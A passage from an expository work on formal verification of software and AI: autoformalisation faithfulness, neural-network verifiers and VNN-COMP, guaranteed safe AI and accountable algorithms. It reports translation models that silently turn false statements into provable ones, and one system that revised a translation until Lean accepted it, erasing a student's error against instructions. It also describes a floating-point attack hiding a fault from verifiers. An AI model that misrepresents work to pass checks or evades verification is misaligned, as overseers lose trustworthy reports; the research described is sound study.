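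Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in software-controlled systems, argues that when software contributes to an accident, it has usually met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. If she is right, proving that code meets its requirements does not address the main cause of such accidents.

### Abstract programs and physical machines

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer attacked verification in "Program Verification: The Very Idea". As Barwise explains in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Fetzer argued that mathematical proof gives certainty only about abstract things, such as an algorithm. A computer is a physical system, and people know how physical systems behave only from experience, which never gives certainty. So no proof can guarantee what will happen when a real machine runs a program, and Fetzer saw little to gain and much to lose in seeking such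 a guarantee.

Ten researchers, including Leveson, replied in a letter printed in *Editorial Process Verification* in Communications of the ACM. They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and criticised the editors for printing it. Their main complaint was that Fetzer had invented the goal he attacked. They wrote that nobody in the field claimed to give an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware, and that many technical papers carefully described the limits of proof. Fetzer answered that he was attacking Hoare's account of verification, and denied having called verification useless. He objected to people pursuing verification in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance. The editor replied that four computer scientists had reviewed the article and that it had gone through four rounds of revision.

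Whether Hoare had made the strong claim depended partly on a quotation. In 1969 he called programming an exact science, in which people can in principle find out all the consequences of running a program from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning". Barwise quoted this in 1989 without the words "in any given environment". The following year Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out the omission and added that Hoare, after calling computers mathematical machines in a later essay, had conceded there that all the actual evidence was against this. Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either a machine's real surroundings or a mathematical description of them, so the missing words did not settle what Hoare had meant. But Hoare also wrote in the 1969 paper that confidence in a program depends on the reliability of the electronics, which favours the ten signatories.

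Barwise's analysis explains why both sides could feel misrepresented. He described a "Fallacy of Identification", in which people confuse a mathematical model with the thing it models. A theorem about a program is about a model of a computer. It holds for the physical computer to the extent that the model fits, and evidence for the fit comes from experience. The same is true of all applied mathematics. An astronomer can predict a satellite's orbit very accurately without proving where the satellite will be. Computers are easier to model than most physical things because people designed them to behave in simple ways. Fetzer was therefore right that proof gives no certainty about machines, but it may still make them more reliable.

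Later searches for bugs in verified software support this judgment. The overflow in Lean's runtime was the kind of gap between a model and the machine that Fetzer had in mind, but it was a rare find after more than 100 million test runs. Every other method of checking software is also subject to physical uncertainty.

Barwise thought the larger difficulty was proving that the algorithm itself is the right one. A proof of program correctness begins with an algorithm that somebody has already chosen, but the whole system is correct only if that algorithm is right for the people and surroundings the computer will work with. Proving that would take a model of the environment and of the users, including what they believe about the program. He wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. He agreed with Smith on this point and cited Smith's paper.

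### False claims that become provable

Writing a specification used to require an expert to think about every line. Language models can now write one in seconds. Translating ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean is called autoformalisation. Most careful measurements of its errors concern mathematical statements, but the same errors can occur in program specifications.

Some of these errors are hard to notice because they make a theorem easier to prove. A statement of the form "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so a theorem whose assumptions can never all hold together is true whatever its conclusion. Logicians call such a theorem vacuously true. A proof assistant accepts its proof because the reasoning is valid.

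The hospital's programmer could cause this by mixing units. The original program compares a score with 6.5, while the version without fractions compares a total with 65. Suppose the programmer copies the wrong number into the original program's specification and writes "if s(x) ≥ 65, the program enrols the patient". The highest possible score is 26, so no patient meets the condition. Both the correct program and one that turned everyone away would satisfy this specification.

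A similar problem occurs in algebra. The claim that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51 is false, because 3<sup>x+2</sup> is 9 × 5, or 45. Here x is a real number, about 1.46. But if x is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) in the formal version, then 3<sup>x</sup> can be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, but never 5. The assumption can't hold, so the false claim becomes provable.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) found that a translation model named Kimina made this change in a problem containing 3<sup>x</sup> = 5. Kimina declared x a real number when the problem had the right number, 45. After the researchers replaced 45 with 51, it declared x a natural number, and the resulting theorem was true.

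To look for such cases on a large scale, the researchers took 12,784 reasoning steps from mathematical solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors, and had a language model alter each step slightly to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a separate proving program tried to prove or refute each translation. The researchers counted a silent correction if the program proved the translation of a false step, and an induced error if it refuted the translation of a correct step.

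They combined the results into a lower bound on unfaithful translation:

lower bound = ½ × (share of correct steps refuted) + ½ × (share of false steps proved) + (share of all steps with no usable translation)

The first two shares count half because each covers only half of the translations. With invented figures of 4, 30 and 6 percent, the bound would be 2 + 15 + 6 = 23 percent. The true rate may be higher, partly because the proving program sometimes finds neither a proof nor a refutation. A translation can also have the right truth value but the wrong meaning. For example, a system that translated every correct step as 0 = 0 and every false step as 0 = 1 would score zero on this measure.

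All four models trained specifically for translation silently corrected many false steps. Goedel, which performed best of the four on correct steps, also corrected false ones most often on the three harder of the four problem sets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did so less often. Cornish and colleagues suspect that the specialised models learned to make these corrections because their training aimed at correct Lean proofs. The corrections may help someone who wants to prove theorems, but they hide errors from someone using the translation to find out whether a claim is false.

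*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs, and reports a similar pattern. Experts judged that the system misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones, more than ten times the rate. In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix, so the two matrices in the product had incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the translation, and the system kept revising it until Lean accepted it, which removed the student's mistake. The system did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong.

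### Statements that compile and statements that are right

Lean compiles any well-formed statement, even one that doesn't mean what its author intended. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues measured the difference in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), using 227 statements from university textbooks. They built an agent on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and use Lean's error messages to repair its output. The agent produced a statement that compiled in 87.2 percent of cases, but two language models acting as judges accepted only 57.7 percent as faithful.

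Some of that difference came from the judges' mistakes. Three human reviewers checked all 67 statements that compiled but failed, and a majority found real errors in 54 and none in the other 13. So about 24 percent of the agent's translations compiled but were wrong. Access to Lean's error messages accounted for most of the agent's improvement in compiling, but nearly half of that improvement consisted of statements that the judges rejected. As in LeanSide, revising a statement until it compiles can change its meaning.

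Newer models did much better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83 percent of the translations by both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21 percent of those it had produced itself without tools. A further review found real translation errors in only 4 of the 54 outputs that GPT-5.2 had rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review, so it was partly assessing its own work. Zhang and colleagues had first compared the review with human judgments, but on the output of older systems. Even so, the result weakens the objection that models can't write down what people mean, at least for textbook mathematics.

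A textbook statement is a favourable case because its terms already have exact definitions. Nobody has such a definition of a patient's need for extra care, and much of what programmers want from ordinary software exists only in their heads. Anthropic's test on known logic bugs is closer to this situation. The model found all 21 bugs when it had the intended rule, but only 8 when it had to infer the rule from the code, probably because faulty code is poor evidence of what its author wanted. From the hospital program with > in place of ≥, a model might reasonably conclude that a score of exactly 6.5 is too low. If the people who supplied the rules knew where the bugs were, the rules may have guided the model towards them, so the result of 21 out of 21 could overstate how well the method works.

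This strengthens De Millo and colleagues' demand that people derive the program and the specification independently. In 1979 the danger was that programmers would adjust each to fit the other. A model that generates a specification from a program can fit one to the other in a single step. If it copies an error from the program into the specification, the proof will succeed despite the error.

### How to check a specification

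The most basic check on a specification is that it contains something. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a project that at first counted a translation as successful if its Lean file compiled. In the first run, all five files passed because empty files compile, and all five were empty. The developers then required at least one substantive declaration, but a definition of a kind of number passed even though the definition consisted only of the word "True". After further fixes, other faulty files still passed, including one that was missing half the theorem.

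To catch vacuous theorems, a person or a program can look for one case that satisfies every assumption. The patient with 5 visits and cost band 8 satisfies the hospital's original precondition, but no record has s(x) ≥ 65. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an automatic check that replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and tries the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict one another. The project added this check after a review of one proof showed that two of the assumptions could not both be true. The statement, about the zeros of certain functions, had been translated into Lean and back into ordinary language, and the result had looked faithful.

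Such contradictions can be very small. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives an example from an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of test problems. The formal version of a problem about a repeating sequence of letters implied that 0 was not a period of the sequence. In Lean, 0 is a period of every sequence, because shifting a sequence by no places leaves it unchanged. A model found the contradiction and could then use it to prove any statement.

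Other specifications have consistent assumptions but require too little. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set reaches a maximum. In the correct version, some point x has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. If the translator swaps the order of the quantifiers, the statement becomes "for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is true of any function because x can be y.

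Deliberately breaking the program can expose a weak specification. If the hospital's team changes ≥ to > and the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't determine what happens at exactly 6.5. In Smith's factoring example, a program that always returns 1 and C would also have exposed the weakness. Cornish and colleagues altered the statements rather than a program, and suggest extending their method to formal specifications.

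Two people or models can also write the specification separately, and a prover can try to show that the versions are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues did this with 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted. Their tools proved 113 pairs equivalent and left the other 70 undecided. A proof of equivalence is good evidence against a random slip but weaker evidence against a shared misunderstanding, and different language models tend to make some of the same errors.

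Results that a proof borrows from elsewhere also need checking. The Lean proof in *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a work of geometry, at first assumed several published results. If one of them had been false as written in Lean, the main theorems could have been vacuously true. The team replaced these assumptions with proofs, one at a time. During the project, an AI agent found wrong claims in two published sources. Deriving a contradiction from these claims in Lean would not have been easy, so an automatic search might have missed the errors.

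Someone has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they want, and careful readers disagree. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of human reviewers agreed on 76 to 91 percent of cases, even though they were judging single mathematical statements. A short specification helps, because people can read all of it and try it on cases where they already know the right answer.

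Comparing formal statements would not have revealed that the specification at Thule omitted the moon. Smith's remedy was to use a system in its real setting for a substantial period, with failures tolerated. Nobody could do that with a system meant to fight a nuclear war, but a hospital can run the program beside its existing procedure for some months without acting on the program's results, and have doctors examine the patients on whom the two disagree.

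## The case for verifying the trained model itself

Doctors can test the learned score by comparing the hospital program's decisions with their own, but only on the patients who come in. Some researchers want a stronger result, a proof about the learned part itself. Once training ends, a model is a fixed formula, and people can prove properties of it whether a person or a statistical procedure chose its numbers. The hospital's score has only two weights, so some proofs are immediate. For instance, both weights are positive, so an extra visit never lowers a patient's score, whatever else is in the record.

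Many learned models are neural networks, which can have anywhere from a few hundred weights to hundreds of billions. Researchers have built tools that prove specific facts about the smaller ones. The most ambitious researchers want to go further and guarantee what an AI system will do in the physical world.

### System, environment and property

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) begins with the three inputs to verification: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. A verifier determines whether S satisfies Φ in E, and usually gives a counterexample if it doesn't. In the hospital example, S is the code with its weights, Φ is the postcondition, and E is only the precondition. For a system that acts on its surroundings, E also has to describe how those surroundings behave.

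Learning makes all three hard to write down. The designers of a self-driving car, for example, may be unable even to list the features of rush-hour traffic that matter. Engineers often model an uncertain environment by allowing any behaviour within broad limits, which is safe because the model then includes more behaviour than can really occur. In traffic this produces too many false alarms, because no way of driving can pass verification if the model allows any other car to swerve at any moment.

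The property is hard to specify because the car has a module that tells people from other objects, and nobody can define a person in terms of pixels. If somebody could, there would be little need to learn the distinction from examples. The system is hard to analyze because a deep network has many parameters and is non-linear. Some systems also keep learning after release, so a proof about their current weights may not apply once those weights change.

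Seshia and his co-authors suggested specifying the whole car instead of the module. "Keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to state and doesn't mention recognition. They also proposed finding assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee the property and that the car can check while it drives, so that it can detect when an assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies. They had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases. The property also depends on the sensors that measure distance, so a car could satisfy it according to its own readings and still hit something the sensors had missed.

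Most work on neural networks instead studies a single network and looks for properties that people can state in terms of its numerical inputs and outputs.

### A proof about two neurons

A neural network consists of small units called neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes it through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron is active when z is positive. Here is a network with two inputs and two neurons:

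f(x) = 2·ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) − ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1)

At the point (1, 0), the output is 2 × 1 − 0 = 2. Suppose we want to prove that f stays at or above 1.5 if each input moves by at most 0.1. The precondition is that x<sub>1</sub> lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x<sub>2</sub> between −0.1 and 0.1, and the postcondition is f ≥ 1.5. This is a robustness property, a claim that the output stays within stated limits for every input within a stated distance of a given one.

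The cheapest method tracks ranges, as in the earlier analysis of the hospital total:

- x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the first ReLU does too.
- x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the second ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2.
- f is therefore at least 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4.

This isn't enough to prove f ≥ 1.5. The calculation combined the first neuron's smallest value, which requires x<sub>1</sub> = 0.9, with the second's largest value, which requires x<sub>1</sub> = 1.1, and no single input produces both.

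A better method splits the problem according to whether the second neuron is active. The first neuron is active throughout the region, so its ReLU can simply go. If the second is inactive, f = 2(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>), which is at least 1.6. If it is active, then

f = 2(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) − (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1) = x<sub>1</sub> − 3x<sub>2</sub> + 1

and this is at least 0.9 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.6. Every input falls under one of the two cases, so f ≥ 1.6 everywhere in the region, which is more than we wanted. No larger bound is possible, because f is exactly 1.6 at (0.9, 0.1).

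### The cost of splitting

Within each case the network is a linear formula, and finding the smallest value of a linear formula over a box is easy. But the number of cases doubles with each uncertain neuron, so ten neurons give 1,024 cases and 300 give 2<sup>300</sup>, a number with 91 digits. Guy Katz and his colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-complete problems that avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists expect that there isn't one.

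The worst case need not occur, because a neuron that is active throughout the region, or inactive throughout it, needs no split. Smaller regions have fewer neurons that need splitting, so it is easier to prove something about tiny changes to one image than about all images. A verifier can also skip combinations of neuron states that cannot occur together.

### Reluplex and collision avoidance

Katz's team presented its proof of NP-completeness together with a tool, Reluplex, and tested the tool on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, such as a left turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

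Reluplex searches for a violation of the property. It gives every neuron two variables, for its values before and after the ReLU, and first solves the linear constraints as if the two were unrelated. Then it finds a neuron whose two values don't fit the ReLU function and adjusts one of them. This may violate other constraints, which then require more adjustments. It splits a neuron into two cases only when repeated adjustments have failed. If the search rules out every case, the property holds.

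The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of possible encounters, not just small changes around one example. Engineers could write them because the inputs are physical quantities with clear meanings. One property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and much slower.

The original runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished, but the same problems are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so the network violated the property in about a quarter of the combinations. Each counterexample is a specific encounter that an engineer can examine, which may be as useful as a proof.

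### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The fastest current tools avoid most of the splitting because they start with better bounds than plain ranges. In the example, the second neuron's sum z lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Over that range ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line 0.5z + 0.1, which meets it at both ends. Putting the line in place of the ReLU gives

f ≥ 2(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) − 0.5(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1) − 0.1 = 1.5x<sub>1</sub> − 2.5x<sub>2</sub> + 0.4

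The smallest value of the right-hand side is 1.35 − 0.25 + 0.4 = 1.5. This proves the original property without a split, because the formula reflects that both neurons depend on the same x<sub>1</sub>. In a network with many layers, the tool carries such lines from layer to layer, a technique called bound propagation.

Straight-line bounds are still too loose to prove f ≥ 1.55, although it is true. Branch and bound handles such cases. The tool computes a bound and stops if that settles the question. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either on one neuron or on the range of one input, and bounds each half. It drops each piece it proves and keeps splitting the rest until none are left, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out. For f ≥ 1.55, one split on the second neuron is enough. Graphics processors can bound many pieces at once, which explains much of the gain in speed since Reluplex.

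In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues distinguish complete methods, which settle every question given enough time, from incomplete ones, which scale better but may fail to confirm a true property. Bound propagation alone is incomplete, but adding branch and bound makes it complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic.

### The 2026 competition

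VNN-COMP has compared these tools every year since 2020. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in all. Each problem consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one.

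α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers. Its developers at Stony Brook University had the AI agent Claude Code write it over two months.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
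|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 68 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

VGG-16, the largest network in the table, was easier for α,β-CROWN to verify than the small transformers, so size is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel, and the network uses simple operations. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain functions that are harder to enclose between straight lines. The transformer set also excluded problems that a simple method could prove.

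The same property can be harder to prove for one network than for another that computes the same function. One set of problems came from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more uncertain neurons without changing the function it computes.

Dolcetti and her colleagues complain that research concentrates on models far smaller than those in real use. They say the competition's networks have a few hundred to a few million parameters, a range that excludes VGG-16. Large language models have hundreds of billions, more than a thousand times as many as even VGG-16. It is also unclear what anyone would prove about a model whose output is a page of text.

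The range of properties has grown faster than the size of the networks. Many problems still ask whether small changes to an image can change its label, but others concern:

- the remaining life of an aircraft part, which must stay within an expected range when the sensor readings lie in given ranges;
- a small flying robot, whose controller must return it to a stable position;
- a database tool, whose estimates must rise when a certain input rises;
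- an object classifier, which must give the same answer when the camera moves slightly.

A new format for specifications also lets people state properties that involve two networks, or the same network applied to two inputs.

A property can be exact and still differ from what its author cares about. The sentence classifiers help recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, or asks it for medical advice. The designers wanted to state that rewording should not change the answer, so they generated variants of each sentence, converted them to lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The property requires the classifier to give the same answer throughout the box, and it was false in 662 of the 1,080 problems. But a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence, so some of these failures may never occur in use. A person could also reword the question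 in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

Verification tools can give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues penalised eight of the 13 tools in the main track for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples. One tool received 955 penalties, which its author attributes partly to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN received one, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. ACT claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The organisers accepted ACT's claims, but that set contains few known counterexamples that could expose a mistake, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

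The proofs of seL4 and CompCert rely on a small checker, but users of a network verifier usually have to trust thousands of lines of optimised code. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

### Proofs over real numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as if it computed with real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after every step. The bound f ≥ 1.6 in the example holds for real numbers, but f is exactly 1.6 at (0.9, 0.1), so a computer that rounded slightly down there would violate it. The bound f ≥ 1.5 leaves a margin of 0.1 for rounding error.

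Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how an attacker can deliberately find such borderline cases. They took an image from a standard test set for which the verifier MIPVerify had proved the network robust, and dimmed it until the proof only just succeeded. Dimming it by less than another ten-millionth would have made the proof fail. They then used the verifier to find the nearby image that came closest to changing the network's answer, and made tiny random changes to its pixels until the running network gave a different label. The proof had ruled out any such image. They searched separately for each software implementation of the network, because each rounds differently.

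A margin for rounding error would block this attack, since it relies on images at the edge of what the verifier can prove. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes an attack that is more serious because it changes the network's behaviour on most inputs. It works because the order of additions can change a floating-point result. In the common 64-bit format, calculating 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>53</sup> from left to right gives 0, because 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format provides, while 2<sup>53</sup> − 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 gives 1.

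We can hide a fault in the two-neuron example this way. Add to f the term

10 × (2<sup>53</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>53</sup> − 1)

In exact arithmetic the term is 0, so the proof that f ≥ 1.6 still holds. A machine that adds from left to right gets −1 inside the brackets, and the output at (1, 0) drops from 2 to −8. A machine that first cancels the two large numbers still outputs 2. A supplier could therefore sell a hospital a network that passes verification but gives wrong outputs only on the hospital's hardware.

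Szász and his co-authors built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the output of the running network correctly. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because it only improves the description of the ideal network, not the one that runs. A verifier would have to model the order of operations on the actual machine, which can change from run to run on parallel hardware. They argue that this kind of verification is much harder computationally.

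Their attack requires somebody to design the network maliciously, so it is little evidence of how often a network designed in good faith would go wrong. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative, since its rounding errors have a known limit. The whole-number version of the hospital test avoids rounding.

The competition has faced the same gap. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted a slightly different one, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers checked every counterexample in one fixed software environment. A counterexample very close to the boundary may still be valid in that environment but invalid in another.

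### Whether the original answer was right

A robustness proof shows only that the network's answers agree with one another. In the usual definition, which Szász and colleagues also use, every input near x must receive the same label that the network gives to x. If the network labels a picture of a cat as a dog, the proof establishes that it will also label every slightly altered version as a dog.

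In the hospital program, the seriously ill patient with 1 visit and cost band 3 scores 2.2. If the record could be wrong by up to 3 visits and 2 cost bands, the score would reach at most 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.6, still below the threshold of 6.5. The refusal is therefore provably robust to such errors, but a doctor would say that it is wrong. Robustness doesn't show that a learned criterion is correct, since one that refused everybody would be perfectly robust.

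Researchers partly correct for this with certified accuracy, the share of test cases that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier also proves robustness. The 2026 competition included six networks trained to make such proofs possible. One labelled 83.5 percent of small colour photographs correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.0 percent when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, had an accuracy of 57.2 percent and a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent. Training a network to withstand larger changes seems to lower its accuracy on unaltered inputs considerably, which matters if mistakes on those inputs are the more common danger.

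Certified accuracy depends on correct labels for the test cases, and it applies only to cases like them. The competition's designers report that one traffic-sign network was right on 96.5 percent of German signs and 81.5 percent of Chinese ones. A proof about small changes to a German sign does not cover a Chinese sign, which lies far outside the stated distance. For the hospital, the correct label would be whether a patient needs extra care, but the records have no such field. Proofs about fairness or accuracy on new cases also start from recorded data.

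The record so far therefore supports a limited case for verifying models. If a network is moderately sized and its inputs have a clear meaning, as in ACAS Xu, people can state useful properties and tools can often prove or disprove them. For images and sentences, the provable properties are mostly about consistency.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and many colleagues, including Seshia and Clark Barrett, make a more ambitious proposal that returns to the whole-system view of Seshia and his co-authors. It requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including uncertainty about those effects. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification according to the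 world model.

The first two components correspond to E and Φ, but they are far larger than anything in VNN-COMP. The specification is about effects in the world, such as whether people come to harm, rather than a network's numerical outputs. The guarantee could be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance, and the proposal allows for weaker and stronger versions of each component. The verifier can sometimes avoid analysing the inside of a large network by checking each plan the network proposes, or by verifying a smaller program that limits what the network may do.

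For the hospital, a world model would have to describe how illness leads people to see a doctor, how visits and costs enter the record, and how extra care changes a patient's health. The specification might require that the program refuse no more than 1 in 1,000 of the patients whom the care would save. This would address all three facts that the original theorem left out, but only as far as the model of illness and care was accurate, and the evidence for that would have to come from medicine.

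Dalrymple also became the first director of Safeguarded AI, a British research programme along these lines at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme aimed to develop languages for writing world models and specifications, use AI to help produce the models and proofs, and test the results in practical fields such as electricity supply.

### The objections and a reply

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raises objections similar to Smith's and Fetzer's. He argues that the harms people worry about most are the hardest to model. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a model of the human body that doesn't exist and measurements that nobody can take. Dickson adds that users can't trust a device's proof certificate on its own. They must also establish that the device matches the description, and keep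 checking, because hardware wears out and people tamper with it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic who also maintains a popular software-testing library, has made a similar case against relying on such guarantees. He doubts whether anyone can write adequate models and specifications for dangers that involve biology and human behaviour, though he knows formal methods well and doesn't dispute that they work on suitable software.

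Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replied to this kind of criticism. He accepts that no proof can prevent physical failures, and says the aim is to put reliable limits on how likely they are and how much damage they do. Engineers already do this for bridges and aircraft with simplified models and safety margins. They can also design new devices to be easy to model, such as hardware that erases its secrets when opened. Omohundro thinks testing will not be enough against very capable AI systems, because they could search for the cases that testers missed.

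The reply is convincing for things that people build, especially computers, which they designed to behave in simple ways. It is less convincing for Dickson's molecule, because nobody designed the human body to be easy to model. One could instead restrict the AI system to ordering molecules from an approved list. That restriction is easy to specify and prove, but it rules out most of what the system might have discovered, and somebody still has to decide what belongs on the list.

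### An impossibility result and its scope

The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a general AI system infallibly, completely and in reasonable time. Here "general" means that the system can carry out any computation and rewrite its own code.

For a fixed system, the main argument applies Rice's theorem to safety. To extend the argument to real machines, which are finite, Gumbau Mezquita cites a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no procedure can confirm every statement that is true of all finite structures. For a system that rewrites itself, the preprint applies Rice's theorem to the property of remaining safe after the next change, which no algorithm can decide for every system. Having a second AI system supervise the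 first doesn't help, because a supervisor able to judge a general system would be just as hard to verify.

Like Rice's theorem, these results rule out only a universal verifier. Gumbau Mezquita says that a proof about one particular system remains possible. The ACAS Xu proofs are examples of such proofs. A trained network with fixed weights, running on a finite machine, has finitely many possible inputs, so it can be checked in principle, though the check may take too long.

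Guaranteed safe AI does not need a universal verifier either. A developer could require a proof for each new version of a system and reject any version without one, even though some of the rejected versions would be safe. The preprint does count against the hope that a single certificate could cover everything a self-modifying system might become. It classes existing safeguards as compromises that give up generality, speed or exactness, and supporters of guaranteed safe AI could accept that description.

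### What would decide between the two sides

Both sides agree that a guarantee holds only relative to its world model. They disagree about whether people can build world models good enough for the harms that matter. Researchers can answer that better from experience with real systems than by proving more theorems.

Electricity grids would be a fair test of this approach. The power-grid networks in VNN-COMP predict how to run a grid, and each problem is to determine whether the predictions could violate limits on power or voltage by more than a set amount. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 problems. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that the changes in demand they consider don't exactly match physical laws, so for networks of this size, verification is already more advanced than the modelling.

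Before putting a controller into use, a team could publish a better model of a real grid and a proved limit on how often the controller will cause a failure. Independent engineers would then try to cause failures, and the operator would record any that occurred over several years. If the failures stayed within the limit, that would be strong evidence for Omohundro's position, at least for engineered systems. Frequent failures from causes the model left out would support Dickson.

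Success with grids would not settle the question for medicine and other fields that involve people, where the critics' case is strongest. There, supporters would need a world model that predicts outcomes for patients whose data were not used to build it, and a specification that doctors and patients accept as a description of harm. A guarantee that depends on analysing the inside of a large language model would also need methods that work on networks a thousand times larger than VGG-16, for properties much more complex than a stable label.

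## The case for proving the procedure and leaving the rule to public review

A hospital has to decide whom to enrol even without a trustworthy model of illness. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed a narrower use of proof that does not require such a model. Decision-makers would prove that they had fixed one rule in advance and applied it to every case, while courts, legislatures and the public would judge whether the rule was good.

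This kind of proof is about particular decisions. The theorem about the hospital program covers every permitted record, but it doesn't show that the hospital ran that program on a given patient's record. Someone might have run an older version or changed the result by hand.

### Procedural regularity

Procedural regularity is the property that a decision-maker fixed a rule in advance and used it for every case. Kroll and colleagues take the idea from the American law of due process. In 1894, for example, the Supreme Court found that a woman had received due process because the law that decided her case applied to everyone in her position and nobody had made it for her alone. For a computer system, they break the property into four guarantees:

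- The decision-maker used the same rule for every decision.
- The decision-maker fixed and recorded the rule before knowing whom it would affect.
- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random choice that the rule requires.

Publishing the source code is not enough, because readers can't tell whether that code made the decision. Many American election offices, for example, have run updated voting software instead of the version officials had certified. Code also reveals little about a learned criterion, because it may contain only the training method and not the resulting weights. Some systems change their weights after every decision, so any published version is soon out of date.

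Disclosure can also do harm. Tax cheats who know which details trigger an audit will avoid them. In the hospital example, a patient with 2 visits and cost band 8 scores 5.6. If the weights were public, that patient could book three unnecessary appointments, raise the score to 6.8 and get in. The hospital also can't publish the inputs, because patients' records are private. Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is often unnecessary, because cryptography can establish the four guarantees while the rule and the records stay secret.

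### Committing to the rule

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. It usually uses a hash function H, which turns a file of any length into a short string of digits. Changing the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.

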